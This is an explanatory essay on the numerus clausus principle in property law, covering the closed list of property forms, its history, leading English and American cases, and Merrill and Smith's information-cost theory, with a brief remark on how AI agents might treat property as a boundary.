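# The Numerus Clausus Principle: Standard Property Forms and What They Tell Strangers

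## Property rights, strangers and the closed list

The numerus clausus, Latin for "closed number", is the rule that only rights of a type on a closed list count as property. People can put nearly anything they like into a contract, and courts will usually enforce it between them. But a right that also holds against people outside the contract must be one of a few recognised types, called property forms, such as full ownership, a lease or a mortgage. Akkermans (2024), in *The Numerus Clausus of Property Rights*, ranks the rule among the fundamental principles of property law and contrasts it with freedom of contract. *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (Merrill and Smith, 2000) draws the same contrast for the common law, the largely judge-made tradition of England and the United States. In that tradition, contract law sets no inherent limit on what people may promise each other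 or for how long, apart from some exceptions such as a promise to commit a crime.

### One house, several rights

Suppose Ruth owns a house and lets it to a tenant for five years. She mortgages the house to a bank, which can sell it if she stops repaying her loan. She also hires a gardener for three years and promises her neighbour that the fence will be painted green every spring. Then she sells the house to Clara, who has never met any of these people.

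Clara gets the house with the tenant in it and, unless Ruth pays off the loan, with the mortgage on it too. The gardener and the neighbour have no claim on her. If Clara sends the gardener away, Ruth owes him compensation because she promised him three years' work. Clara agreed to none of these arrangements, so her consent cannot explain why only some of them bind her. The difference is in the type of right. The gardener has a right in personam, which binds only particular people, in this case Ruth. The tenant and the bank have rights in rem, which are rights over a thing and bind everyone, including people who never agreed to them. Ruth's ownership was the plainest right in rem. The postman and any teenager looking for a short cut had to respect her garden, although neither had made an agreement with her.

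Merrill and Smith (2001), in *The Property/Contract Interface*, distinguish rights in personam from rights in rem by who owes the duty. A right in personam holds against identified individuals, while a right in rem holds against a large and indefinite class. Both categories extend beyond contract and property. A court judgment can create a duty in personam where no contract exists, and the right not to be assaulted holds against everyone, though it is not a property right. Merrill and Smith classify leases, trusts and security interests (a lender's claims on particular assets, such as a mortgage) as hybrids, closer to contract in some relations and closer to property in others.

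The lease is the awkward case. *Numerus Clausus and the Development of New Real Rights in South Africa* (van der Merwe, 2002) traces the tenant's protection to an old Dutch maxim, *huur gaat voor koop*, "lease goes before sale". Jurists thought it unfair that a tenant who had settled in for some years should lose the home because the landlord chose to sell. In South Africa today, the buyer also takes over the landlord's duty to maintain the property. A long lease binds the buyer only if it appears in the registry, the public record of who holds which rights in which things. A short lease binds the buyer once the tenant moves in. The buyer can therefore find out about a lease by checking the registry or seeing that a tenant occupies the property.

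A German buyer would also have to let Ruth's tenant stay. Yet Heinze, in *Privatautonomie und Typenzwang im Sachenrecht*, a German study of party freedom in property law, denies that the tenant's protection is a property right, while English law treats the lease as one of its two main forms of landholding. Being on the closed list and binding a buyer usually go together, but not always.

### The menu

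The main common-law forms look like this in plain words.

| Form | What its holder has |
|---|---|
| Full ownership ("fee simple") | Possession with no end date, which the owner can sell, give away or leave to heirs |
| Life estate | Possession until a particular person dies, after which the property goes to someone else or back to the grantor |
| Lease | Possession for a period, usually in return for rent |
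| Co-ownership | A share in a thing that several people own at the same time |
| Trust | For the trustee, title and management; for the beneficiaries, the benefit |
| Easement | A limited use of someone else's land, such as a right of way |
| Mortgage | A lender's claim on land as security for a debt |

The number of property forms depends on how one counts subtypes. Merrill and Smith put the American total at more than a dozen, and add that among the forms of landholding, only full ownership and the fixed-term lease matter much in everyday practice. Fewer forms are available for movable things than for land. Patents, copyrights and trademarks are also forms, on a separate list.

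In England, section 1 of the *Law of Property Act 1925* sets out part of the list. It allows only two estates, or forms of landholding, to exist "at law": full ownership and the lease. It also allows a few lesser rights that can burden land: easements, rentcharges (periodic payments due from a piece of land), mortgages, certain similar charges and some rights of entry. All other interests in land "take effect as equitable interests". Equity is a second body of English rules, developed in the Court of Chancery. Equitable interests generally bind outsiders less reliably than legal ones, especially a buyer who had no way of knowing about them. An English life estate can therefore exist only in equity.

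The closed list still leaves owners many choices. It doesn't restrict the size or shape of a parcel, the buildings on it or its price, so Ruth can sell a star-shaped half of her garden for whatever a buyer will pay. She can leave the house to her brother for life and then to her niece, or attach a condition, such as one that ends a widow's interest if she remarries. She can also combine forms, so that two friends hold a lease as co-owners. A trust allows more complex arrangements, because the trustee holds a simple title that outsiders can deal with, while the beneficiaries have more complex interests under the trust.

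The law fixes the basic character of each form: how long it lasts, whether and how its holder can transfer it, and who inherits it. Ruth cannot write her own version of these rules and expect courts to enforce it against Clara. She also cannot freely apply a form used for land to other kinds of property. For example, she can burden her land with a servitude, which is a right over another's property, such as a right of way, that binds later owners too. If she sells her piano on the condition that it never leave town, the first buyer must keep that promise, but the next buyer very probably takes the piano free of it, since Merrill and Smith find English precedent and most American precedent against servitudes on movable goods.

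### Closed in number, fixed in content

German lawyers divide the rule into two parts, a distinction that is useful well beyond Germany. *Typenzwang*, roughly "compulsory types", means that only the listed types of property right exist. *Typenfixierung*, "fixing of types", means that the content of each type is also set. Akkermans means both parts when he describes a limit on the number and content of property rights. Without the second part, the first would do little, because parties could give a listed name, such as "easement", to any right they wanted.

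The pledge shows that parties who choose a type on the list may not rewrite it. In German law, a pledge depends for its existence on the debt it secures. Heinze cites a ruling of the German Federal Court of Justice that this dependence is mandatory, so a borrower and a lender cannot agree to a free-standing pledge even if both want one.

Chang and Smith (2015) point out in *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property* that, in practice, a large enough change to the content of an old form is hard to tell from a new form, and that the strict rule forbids both anyway. They also explain that the list is not closed to the legislature, which can add a form, abolish one or change its content at any time. On the traditional view, private parties and courts cannot do any of these things.

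Heinze separates those last two prohibitions, at least conceptually. The conventional German rule limits which lesser rights *parties* can carve out of ownership by agreement. Whether *judges* may recognise wholly new exclusive rights, in data for example, is a different question. A legal system could therefore strictly limit what parties create while leaving judges freer to recognise new rights.

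### Where the rule came from

Van der Merwe traces the principle to Roman law, as its Latin name suggests. On his account, Roman law recognised ownership, servitudes and real security such as pledges, and later added two long-term rights over land. It kept the list short so that land would not accumulate burdens that bound every later owner. Goessens (2010), in *De historische oorsprong van het numerus clausus beginsel in het goederenrecht*, a Belgian study of the rule's origins, argues that the Romans had no such principle. They limited lawsuits instead. A claimant needed one of the set formulas drawn up by the praetor, the magistrate in charge of litigation, and only a few of these covered claims to things. Medieval and early modern jurists later looked for a right behind each type of lawsuit and began to list these rights. The best-known list, published by Heinrich Hahn in 1639, had five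 entries (ownership, servitude, possession, pledge and inheritance), but Hahn meant it to classify rights, not to exclude others.

The difference may have mattered little to a Roman landowner, since a right that no court would hear was of little use. But it matters for the history because, if Goessens is correct, the closed list as a deliberate limit on private invention is a modern idea, and the list was far from closed in the centuries in between. Van der Merwe cites a count of 40 categories of property right under feudal law, including hunting rights, hearth-money, turf taxes and a family's right to buy back land that a member had sold.

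French reformers after the Revolution wanted to abolish the tangle of feudal property rights. Merrill and Smith link the numerus clausus closely to that effort, and find it ironic that modern critics attack the rule as a feudal relic when the French embraced it to undermine feudal hierarchy. The French list was never completely closed. Article 543 of the Civil Code of 1804 names ownership, rights of enjoyment and servitudes, but in 1834 a French court treated the system as open in the *Caquelard* case. In the leading English case, decided the same year, the Lord Chancellor ruled the other way and warned against new rights attached to property "at the fancy or caprice of any owner". English writers have called such rights "fancies" ever since.

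Goessens gives the decisive role to the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who separated the law of things from the law of obligations and left private parties no power to create rights in rem, which civil lawyers call "real rights". The drafters of the German Civil Code, in force from 1900, adopted this view. In 1888 they wrote, in Merrill and Smith's translation, "The number of real rights is therefore necessarily a closed one," but they gave few reasons. Heinze thinks a likely motive was the worry of Reinhold Johow, who drafted the property part, that owners would split off powers at will, as the older law allowed, until what remained no longer deserved to be called ownership. Otto von Gierke, a prominent critic of the draft code, warned at the time of ossification.

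Common-law countries arrived at much the same practice without a name for it. In a system built on a code, the rule follows almost logically, because the code is the only source of law and a form it leaves out does not exist. Common-law judges regularly make law, and common-law theory allows them to add new forms. Merrill and Smith observe that judges mostly decline to add them and treat the existing forms as a list for the legislature to change, often without seeming to notice that they are following a general rule.

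### The buyer and the passer-by

A stranger here means anyone bound by a property right they took no part in creating. Clara was a stranger when she first came to view the house, and so was the postman, but they needed to know very different things.

Clara, the possible buyer, has to know what she would acquire. That includes whether there is a tenant and until when, how large the mortgage is, whether the neighbour has a right of way across the back garden, and whether Ruth can sell the whole house or holds it only for life. A bank considering a loan against the house is in the same position, as is anyone who might rent it. The postman, as a passer-by, has to know only what to avoid. It doesn't matter to him whether the person behind the door is an owner, a tenant or a trustee, unless he wants to come in, when he must ask someone who can give permission. Merrill and Smith recognise both positions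 when they write that outsiders need information either to avoid violating a right or to decide whether to acquire it. They call the burden of getting that information measurement cost.

The two strangers also face different legal duties. Vargas Weil (2026), in *‘Stability and Change in Modern Property Law’ (Hart, 2025)*, takes the distinction from the legal philosopher James Penner. One duty is a general duty to keep off what belongs to others. The other duties are specific and "run with" the thing to whoever owns it next. Vargas Weil argues that in English and German law the numerus clausus restricts new general duties more than new specific ones. Without legislation, private parties have almost no power to create new duties for the world at large, so Ruth and her neighbour could not agree between themselves that postmen must whistle on the path. Private parties can more easily create duties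 that bind later owners, provided those duties fit a recognised form. A properly created right of way therefore binds Clara, but the promise about green paint does not.

Most of the distinctions in the menu above therefore serve the buyer, and a passer-by doesn't need to know any of them.

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as buying, editing or deleting on someone's behalf, can meet other people's property in either position. The legibility of property is how easily a stranger can tell what a right requires, where it applies and who can waive it. The question is whether this legibility is what would let agents use property as a boundary on their own actions.

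## What courts do with newly invented property rights

Strangers can understand property rights only if courts hold people to the list of standard forms. Courts usually don't have to enforce the list, because lawyers draft within it. Disputes arise when someone invents a right and tries to enforce it against a person who never agreed to it. The standard examples are three nineteenth-century decisions, and the invented right failed in all of them.

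### Limestone, pleasure boats and the father's side

In *Keppell v Bailey* (1834), the buyers of an ironworks had agreed, for themselves and all later owners, to take all their limestone from one quarry and carry it on one railroad. After the works changed hands again, Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, held that the promise was a valid contract between the people who made it, but could not bind a new owner because it was not one of the recognised servitudes.

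Brougham saw no harm in letting people make themselves liable for damages as freely as they liked, but he objected to letting owners invent new burdens on land. Every field and house might then come with its own peculiar terms, and a buyer could hardly know what rights and duties he was acquiring. Merrill and Smith see in this passage an early version of their own theory, in which an invented right makes extra work even for people dealing in other property. They also note that Brougham did not rely on other possible objections to the promise. He found that it neither lasted too long nor restrained trade unlawfully, and the works could clearly still be sold, since someone had just bought them.

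In *Hill v Tupper* (1863), the court refused to enforce a new kind of property right against a stranger, who was a competitor of the man claiming it. The Basingstoke Canal company had granted Mr Hill the sole right to put pleasure boats on its canal. Mr Tupper, who had an inn at Aldershot, occasionally let customers take his own boats out on it, and Hill sued him. The court held that Hill had only a personal licence from the company, because an easement must benefit a piece of land and this right benefited a boating business. Hill therefore had no claim against Tupper, and to stop him he had to get the company to act as owner of the canal.

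Student guidance from Oxford University Press uses the case to show that intention alone cannot create a new type of property right. Hill and the company may well have meant to create a property right, but the right was of a type not on the list. As a result, anyone else who wanted to row on the canal needed permission only from its owner.

In the American case, *Johnson v. Whiton* (1893), Royal Whiton's will left a third of his estate to his granddaughter Sarah "and her heirs on her father's side" and the rest to his other grandchildren. The five grandchildren later agreed to sell some of the land. The buyer paid a deposit, then refused their deed and sued to get his money back, arguing that Sarah did not have full ownership to sell. Holmes, writing for the highest court of Massachusetts, ruled against the buyer because Sarah did have full ownership and the words about her father's side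 had no effect.

Holmes reasoned partly from local inheritance law. In England, inherited land had traditionally stayed on the side of the family it came from, so a grant limited to one side copied existing law. Massachusetts had no such rule, so there the limit was "a new kind of inheritance", which no private person could create. Holmes added that it would be most unfortunate if a will could stop owners from giving clear title for generations.

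That worry about clear title is weaker than it seems. If the closed list is meant to keep land easy to sell, it does so badly. Merrill and Smith point out that Whiton could have used two rights on the list to get roughly what he wanted, by leaving the land to Sarah for life and then to her heirs on her father's side. A buyer would then have faced many possible claimants.

### Finding the nearest form

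When a grant fits none of the recognized forms, courts usually enforce the form closest to what the parties wrote, or the one that makes the best policy, rather than leave the holder with nothing. Many of the examples involve leases. American law has four kinds: the lease for a fixed term; the periodic tenancy, which renews each month or year until someone gives notice; the tenancy at will, which either side can end at any time; and the tenancy at sufferance, which arises when a tenant stays on after the lease has ended.

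A lease "for the duration of the war" fits none of the standard lease forms, because nobody can say at the start how long it will last. Merrill and Smith report that most courts have treated such a lease as a periodic tenancy or a tenancy at will. A tenant who expected to stay until the war ended could then receive notice to leave long before that. The minority of courts that protected the tenant mostly did so by redefining the fixed term. In 1946, for instance, a court in Washington, D.C., held that a fixed term only had to be certain to end at some point.

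The English Court of Appeal refused to make that allowance in *Lace v Chantler* (1944) and held that a letting for the duration of the Second World War was ineffective. The requirement behind this ruling dates back to at least 1563. In *Berrisford (FC) v Mexfield Housing Co-operative Limited*, Lord Neuberger (2011) quotes a judge of that year who thought that a lease must have a certain beginning, length and end, and that words which leave these unclear "are but babble".

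A competent lawyer can avoid the rule by writing the lease for fifty years unless the war ends sooner. The law has long allowed fixed terms with conditions attached, and in most wars this one gives the tenant the same result as the forbidden lease. Critics say this puts form over substance. Merrill and Smith answer that the criticism is fair only if a stranger can understand both versions with the same effort.

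The two versions may burden a buyer differently. Suppose someone is considering buying a house in 1944 and finds a tenant in it. Under either version, he has to guess when the war will end, and perhaps argue about what counts as its end. But if the lease runs for at most fifty years, he knows that the tenant must be out by 1994, and he can work out the least the house is worth to him by assuming the tenant stays until then. The open-ended version gives him no such date. Still, a buyer who expects the war to last two more years may not value the fifty-year limit much.

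The fifty-year trick also indicates whom the rule disadvantages. Merrill and Smith accept that people with good lawyers can almost always get what they want using the standard forms, but a court may assign the arrangements of people with poor advice, or none, to a standard form they never chose.

The existing form that a court chooses for a new right can matter a great deal. American law has no form called a "lease for life", so courts faced with one have had to choose between a life estate, which protects the tenant, and a tenancy at will, which does not. A Minnesota court chose the life estate in 1909. A Texas court chose the tenancy at will in 1972, but a higher court later set aside that judgment on other grounds.

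New York's highest court had the same problem in *Garner v. Gerrish* (1984). It rejected the argument for a tenancy at will as resting on an "antiquated notion" and objected that this result would defeat the parties' intentions. It was less clear about what it recognised instead, describing a life tenancy that the tenant could end at will, which sounds like an ordinary life estate, but still calling the arrangement a lease. Merrill and Smith think the decision can be read either as recognising an ordinary life estate or, more boldly, as showing that the court was ready to enforce a new form because the parties wanted it. A stranger who comes across a lease for life can therefore be fairly confident that it will turn out to be one of the known types, but will not know which one.

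### A monthly tenancy that lasted ninety years

The most elaborate rescue comes from an English case involving Mexfield, a housing co-operative that a bank had founded to help borrowers in difficulty. In 1993 Mexfield bought Ruza Berrisford's house in Barnet and let it back to her "from month to month" for £89 a week. She could leave on a month's notice, but Mexfield could end the agreement only if her rent was 21 days late, she broke another term, she stopped being a member of the co-operative, or Mexfield resolved to dissolve itself.

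Berrisford fell behind with the rent but soon paid off the arrears. In 2008 Mexfield gave her notice anyway, without relying on any of the agreed grounds. Its lawyers argued that an agreement with no certain end could not be a lease, so she had only an ordinary periodic tenancy, which Mexfield could end by giving notice. The High Court and the Court of Appeal reluctantly accepted this argument.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed her appeal, though by an odd route. Before 1926, judges treated a lease of uncertain length as a tenancy for the tenant's life. The Law of Property Act 1925 then converted leases for life at a rent into 90-year terms, which the landlord can end by notice once the tenant has died. Berrisford's monthly arrangement was therefore a 90-year lease that either side could end early only as the agreement allowed.

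Neuberger saw "no apparent practical justification" for the rule against leases of uncertain length, which he had to work around. He kept it because lawyers had regarded it as fundamental for centuries, the 1925 Act seemed to assume it, and a change might upset existing titles. Neither side had asked him to abolish it. The House of Lords had also confirmed it in 1992, in a case about land let until a council needed it to widen a road, though most of the judges did so reluctantly.

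A lease can be saved this way only if the tenant is a human, since a company has no lifetime. Neuberger was strongly inclined to think that Berrisford would have kept her home even if her lease could not have been saved, because she could have held Mexfield to its promise as a contract. But that contract would not have bound anyone who bought the house from Mexfield. Brougham had made the same distinction in the limestone case, between the person who made the promise and later owners of the property.

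The judgment arguably did not make property rights easier to understand. A prospective buyer of the house would have read an agreement that ran from month to month, and would have needed a land law specialist to explain that it ran for 90 years. Recasting keeps the number of forms small, but to understand a document, a stranger may still have to know how judges will recast it.

### When judges added a form

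Judges have also recognised new property rights, and the best-known case concerns Leicester Square in London. In 1808 Tulk sold the square's central garden to Elms and kept several of the surrounding houses. Elms promised, for himself and later owners, to keep the garden open and free of buildings. The garden passed through several owners to Moxhay, whose deed did not contain the promise, though he admitted he had known of it when he bought. According to Cornerstone Barristers, a barristers' chambers, Moxhay cut down several trees and shrubs, pulled down the railings and put up a hoarding. Tulk obtained an injunction, and Moxhay asked the Lord Chancellor to lift it.

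Moxhay's lawyer had a strong precedent in *Keppell v Bailey*, where Brougham had said that knowing about an unauthorised burden did not oblige a buyer to honour it. Lord Cottenham, who was now Lord Chancellor, found for Tulk without calling on Tulk's lawyers to speak. His reasoning in the High Court of Chancery's *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) is about fairness. The promise would have lowered the price of the garden, and it would be unjust if Elms could resell the garden for more the next day because the next owner was free of the promise. If promises lapsed on resale, nobody could safely sell part of their land. Cottenham thought Brougham could not have meant what his words suggested, and disagreed with him if he had.

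Taken literally, this reasoning would have undone much of the closed list, because a buyer who knows of any burden pays less for the land. Later judges set limits that Cottenham had not. According to Merrill and Smith, the promise must benefit other land nearby and concern the land it burdens, and the buyer must have had notice of it. They call the original decision "pure judicial entrepreneurship", but it led to one more form with fixed content.

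Courts also treat promises to act differently from promises to refrain. Bevan (2018) explains in *The doctrine of benefit and burden* that a positive covenant, a promise to do something, still cannot directly bind later owners of land at law. The Court of Appeal has preserved an indirect method: an owner who claims the benefit of an arrangement, such as the use of a shared road, may have to accept the burden that goes with it. If Ruth had promised her neighbour never to build on the lawn, instead of promising to paint the fence, the promise could have bound Clara as a later owner of the house.

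American judges have created new property rights most freely in intellectual property. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court let a news agency stop a rival from taking its reports, although no copyright protected them. The majority insisted that it was restraining unfair competition and had created no property right. Justice Brandeis dissented because he thought any such right should come from Congress.

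The right of publicity is a clearer breach of the closed list. It lets celebrities stop others from using their image or voice commercially without consent. Merrill and Smith cite a count of 27 states that had the right around 2000. Courts had recognised it in 17, and legislatures alone had created it in the other ten. Its scope varied so much between states that the American Bar Association proposed a uniform federal law. This variation may not be evidence against letting judges invent forms, since ten legislatures writing separate statutes could produce similar variation.

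Both sets of exceptions are towards the edge of property law, in rights over other people's land and in intangible things. Merrill and Smith find very little deviation from the standard ways of holding land itself. For example, some wills give a widow a house for life with the power to sell or bequeath it outright. Courts disagree on whether she has a life estate or full ownership, but none has recognised a new estate in between.

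### A steady practice with unsteady reasons

The judges in these cases did much the same thing for different reasons. Brougham feared confusion among buyers, while Holmes relied on inheritance law and the saleability of land. The court in *Hill v Tupper* asked whether the right served a piece of land, and Neuberger could find no practical reason for the rule he applied. American lawyers have paid little attention to Holmes's opinion. Merrill and Smith observe that *Johnson v. Whiton* has all the qualities of a leading case, including a famous author, yet the index to a sixteen-volume treatise on property omits it.

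Decisions like these are good evidence that judges habitually refuse to recognise new kinds of property right, though they usually leave the contract in force between the parties. The decisions don't show whether this habit saves anybody time or money. Nobody in *Keppell v Bailey* measured how long buyers of ironworks spent reading deeds, or compared them with buyers in a country where such promises ran with the land. The cases are also a skewed sample, because a practising lawyer regards the chance of winning a new form as too remote to take seriously, and so most inventions are presumably abandoned before they reach a court.

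Pomeroy (2014), in *The Shape of Property*, doubts that judges weigh information costs. He argues that if they did, they would do it throughout property law, yet most of American property law is a jumble. The country has more than 3,000 counties or their equivalents, each with its own system and customs for recording documents, and states differ on what a creditor may seize from a debtor. He attributes the short list of property forms to old English statutes that protected the Crown's revenue. This is a good objection to the idea that judges weigh costs and benefits. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the list keeps costs down, because a rule can have that effect whatever its makers intended.

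### Conditions that travel with goods and copies

Sellers of goods have often wanted to impose conditions that bind whoever has the goods next, as the ironworks promise was meant to do. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone gave a commercial reason for an old ban on leaving goods to one person after another. He argued that such rights would cause endless lawsuits because goods are easily lost or destroyed and trade needs them to circulate. The courts eventually allowed these successive gifts when they were made by will. They were firmer about conditions on use and resale, like the one on Ruth's piano. The Court of Chancery wavered before refusing to enforce such conditions as servitudes, and the US Supreme Court appeared to agree in 1911.

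Zechariah Chafee, an American legal scholar, examined these conditions in 1928 and again in 1956, after a New Hampshire court had broken with the general view. Merrill and Smith report that he saw no major ill effects from the law's refusal to recognise servitudes on goods, and found that people rarely attempted them except to fix resale prices. This suggests that the frustration cost, which is what parties lose when the law refuses the exact right they wanted, was small, though it is one scholar's impression and dates from before software.

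Sellers have also tried to use patents to attach conditions to goods. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and not pass the empties to anyone else. Impression Products acquired empties, refilled them and sold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a patent holder's patent rights in an item end when it sells that item, whatever the buyer has promised. Lexmark could still enforce the promise as a contract against its own customers. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars, whose business would suffer if the makers of the cars' parts kept their patent rights after the first sale.

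A company can avoid this result by licensing the copy instead of selling it, as software companies commonly do. Christina Mulligan discusses such restrictions in *A Numerus Clausus Principle for Intellectual Property* (2013) and argues that the case for a closed list is even stronger for intellectual property than for land. The law blog Written Description lists some of her examples: Microsoft licences that forbid resale, a television series released on DVD with a new soundtrack because the producers could not license the old songs again, and buyers unsure what rights they had in music from iTunes. Another example is the confusion that followed when the copyrights in the Betty Boop cartoons and in the character went to different owners.

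Her proposal is narrower than its title suggests. She wants standard forms only where they would do more good than harm, since they can defeat what the parties intended and prevent sellers from charging different prices for different uses. The case is weaker for patents, because the parties tend to know what they are doing and patents expire fairly soon. A central registry of patent licences might deal with the confusion more easily. The case is stronger for copyright, because consumers accept licences they have not read. Written Description notes that even Chief Justice Roberts has admitted to skipping the fine print.

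For digital copies, Mulligan therefore suggests letting the owner resell or give away a copy as long as only one device uses it at a time, which is close to what buyers already expect. She also considers forbidding copyright owners to split their exclusive rights among different holders. Unlike the old land cases, her examples show people confused by unusual terms, but they do not show how common the confusion is or how much harm it does.

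Mulligan also applies the lesson to land. She thinks the experience of copyright counts against an argument made by property developers in Texas. They had argued that they should receive a share of the price each time a house they had built was resold, much as a copyright owner can keep collecting, and that this would be efficient.

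## The information-cost theory of Merrill and Smith

In a 2000 article, Merrill and Smith turned Lord Brougham's worry about confused buyers into an economic theory. According to the theory, people who create an unusual right make it more costly for others to find out what a right contains. The creators have no reason to take this "measurement cost" into account.

### The Monday watch

Suppose a hundred people each own a watch. One of them, A, wants to sell B the right to use his watch on Mondays and keep it himself for the rest of the week. They can agree to this by contract. A could also sell the whole watch, sell a life estate in it or make B a co-owner. But according to Merrill and Smith, American law does not let him give B a property right to use the watch on Mondays, which would still hold against the watch's next owner.

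Now suppose that A could sell B the right to use his watch on Mondays, and that people hear that one of the hundred owners has made such a sale, but not which one. The sale affects A and B, anyone who later acquires an interest in that watch, and everyone who deals with any other watch or has to avoid interfering with one.

A and B can protect their own interests. A may regret the deal, for instance if B resells the Mondays to someone A dislikes, but he can foresee that risk and set his price accordingly. An owner can presumably destroy his own watch, so it would be odd to forbid him from merely reducing its value.

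Later holders of the watch have to make sense of an arrangement they did not choose, but they may need less protection than they seem to, because they will pay less for a watch with a complicated title. Its market value therefore drops as soon as A makes the deal, so A bears the loss from confusing a buyer who may not turn up for twenty years. He may misjudge that loss, but an official, who is further from the deal and has less to lose, would probably do no better.

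A's sale of his Mondays also affects the other ninety-nine owners. When F considers buying E's watch, he now has to check that it comes with all seven days, which makes the watch harder to sell even though E has done nothing to it. Neither E nor F deals with A, so the price A gets for his Mondays does not reflect their trouble. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. A is like a driver who joins a crowded road and considers his own delay but not the delay he causes the drivers behind him.

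In Merrill and Smith's example, the Monday sale is worth $10 to A and adds $1 to the costs of each of the hundred watch owners, including A. A gains $9 and the others lose $99 in total, so the group is $90 worse off. In principle, the other ninety-nine could pool their money and pay A $20 to drop the idea, which would leave everyone better off, but organising the payment would almost certainly cost too much.

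Extending the same figures shows when a ban makes sense. A pays only his own share of the added cost, so he will sell his Mondays whenever that cost is below $10 per owner. The hundred owners as a group gain only if the cost is below $0.10 each. A ban therefore helps when the cost is between $0.10 and $10, because A would sell even though the group would lose. Below $0.10, a ban would block a sale that benefits the group, and above $10 A wouldn't sell anyway. With a thousand owners, the lower limit falls to one cent.

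### How much does F really have to check?

The $1 is an assumption, and it looks high for a single Monday right. F has about a one in a hundred chance of picking the affected watch. Unless he is unusually cautious, he will spend a dollar on checking only if losing the Mondays would cost him $100 or more.

Merrill and Smith worry more about a legal system that enforces any right people invent. F would then have to consider Tuesday rights, rights to wear the watch at weddings, and divisions nobody has thought of yet. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, to which people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, to which they can't, and suggest that F might be unable to insure himself against uncertainty. This is a better argument for a closed list than the Monday right alone, because a well-known Monday right could be added to the list as another form.

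Schroeder and Carlson (2025), in *Property and Information*, reject the example. They found no case in which a court refused to enforce a time-share in a watch, and they did find a company that offers something like one, sending customers a different luxury watch every couple of months for an annual fee. Both findings are weak evidence, because a company can rent out watches by contract without any new property right, and we would expect no cases if few people wanted to own a watch on Mondays. Epstein's *Past and Future*, a paper from the mid-1980s, gives nearly the same example for land. The common law did not allow one person to hold an estate for Mondays and another for Tuesdays, and legislatures had to pass special statutes before resorts could sell time-shares.

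Schroeder and Carlson are more persuasive when they point out that anyone buying a watch already runs the risk that the seller stole it or only rented it. A buyer who checks for this will probably also learn, with little extra effort, whether someone else owns the right to use the watch on Mondays.

They also ask why F has to check. If the reason is that the law allows Monday rights, he has to check even if A never sells one, so A's sale is not to blame. In Merrill and Smith's watch story, the need to check follows a rumour of an actual sale, but later in their article it comes from the mere possibility of one.

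If every sale adds $1 to each owner's costs, every sale loses the group $90, and a ban is right however many owners want to sell. But suppose instead that the group bears a single $100 cost when the law first permits Monday rights. Ten owners who each gained $10 would cover that cost, and an eleventh would make the permission worthwhile. The case for leaving a right off the list then depends on how few people want it.

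The example also mostly concerns buyers, because a passer-by knows to leave a stranger's watch alone whatever day it is. He has to learn that rule once and then apply it, and Sarnoff (2024), in *The Information Costs of Exclusion*, treats the cost of learning it separately from the cost of applying it.

Merrill later gave this difference more weight. In *Property as Modularity*, he describes a parcel of land where strangers face a simple rule to keep out, possible buyers face a set of formal rules, and insiders such as co-owners can make almost any arrangement they like. He thinks Smith's later view of property as a system of modules, which hide their inner details from outsiders, explains this better than the "simple" idea of optimal standardisation did.

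The 2000 theory explains why the closed list leaves so many choices unrestricted. F can see whether E's watch is a Timex or a Rolex, so he gains little from a law that standardises watches, but he can't see the watch's legal features. Yet the law allows conditions such as "until she remarries", which he can't see either. Merrill and Smith answer that such conditions use everyday words and now appear almost only inside trusts, where outsiders need not deal with them.

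### Frustration costs and the grammar of property

If measurement cost were all that mattered, the best list would have one entry, probably full ownership. Ruth could then sell her house, but she could not give a tenant or a bank any right that Clara would have to respect. Leaving a form off the list imposes a frustration cost on the people who wanted to use it.

Merrill and Smith think these costs are fairly low, because people can combine existing forms. The wartime tenant could get what he wanted from a fifty-year lease with a condition attached. He would pay more for legal advice, which they compare to paying a pollution tax. People who badly want an unusual arrangement will pay the extra expense, while others will settle for something that strangers find easier to understand. The comparison is imperfect, because a pollution tax rises with the amount of pollution, but the legal expense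 does not necessarily rise with the burden on strangers.

Merrill and Smith use an analogy with language to explain how much people can do by combining forms. The forms are the vocabulary and the rules for combining them are the grammar. English speakers can put one sentence inside another without limit, as in "Ruth thinks that Clara knows that the roof leaks". Similarly, a tenant can grant a sublease and the subtenant can grant another. Any number of people can share a lease or own a house together. About a dozen forms therefore yield an unlimited number of arrangements, so the number of forms is a poor measure of what people can do with them.

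Merrill and Smith also expect strangers to understand a combination of familiar rights more easily than a custom-made right with the same effect. Similarly, the linguist Noam Chomsky observed that his nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is easier to remember than the same words in reverse, because it follows the rules of grammar. Their expectation is plausible for lawyers, who know the standard rights, but a lay buyer might find a term lasting "until the war ends" clearer than a fifty-year term that ends early if the war does.

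The analogy with language also fails in one important respect, because people coin new words all the time and nobody needs to stop them. Merrill and Smith accept this and say that, on who should set the standard, property is closer to weights and measures than to everyday speech.

### The best number of forms

Merrill and Smith combine the two kinds of cost in a simple model of the number of property forms. Each new form gives strangers one more type of right to recognise and more chances to make a mistake, but it saves some people from frustration. The model assumes that legal systems adopt the simplest and most widely useful forms first, starting with full ownership. Later forms are more complicated and fewer people need them, so each one is harder to measure than the one before and saves less frustration.

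The number of forms is best when the cost of measuring one more equals the frustration cost it would save. If *M(p)* is the total measurement cost and *F(p)* the total frustration cost with *p* forms, their sum is lowest where *M′(p)* = −*F′(p)*. Below that number, adding a form reduces frustration costs by more than it raises measurement costs.

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Form added | Frustration saved | Measurement cost | Measurement cost with a registry |
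|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Fifth | 4 | 16 | 8 |

Without a registry, the list should stop at three forms, because the fourth saves 8 and costs 12. A registry that halves every measurement cost makes the fourth form worth having, though not the fifth.

The theory therefore predicts that the closed list should loosen when registries or other notice make rights easier to measure, because the best number of forms goes up. Merrill and Smith find some support for this in history. Reformers in nineteenth-century England saw simpler property rights and a land registry as alternative ways to cut the cost of investigating titles, though they might use both. Once lenders could file public notice of their security interests, the law relaxed its strict limits on the types of security they could take. Merrill and Smith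 expected electronic notice to weaken the closed list further, and the same reasoning would apply to machines that could read titles cheaply.

Theriault, in *The Numerus Clausus, Human Capital and the Optimality of Satisficing*, thinks all current theories based on strangers' information costs have the same implication. She would rather explain the closed list as a strong legal preference for exclusion rules over more detailed rules about use.

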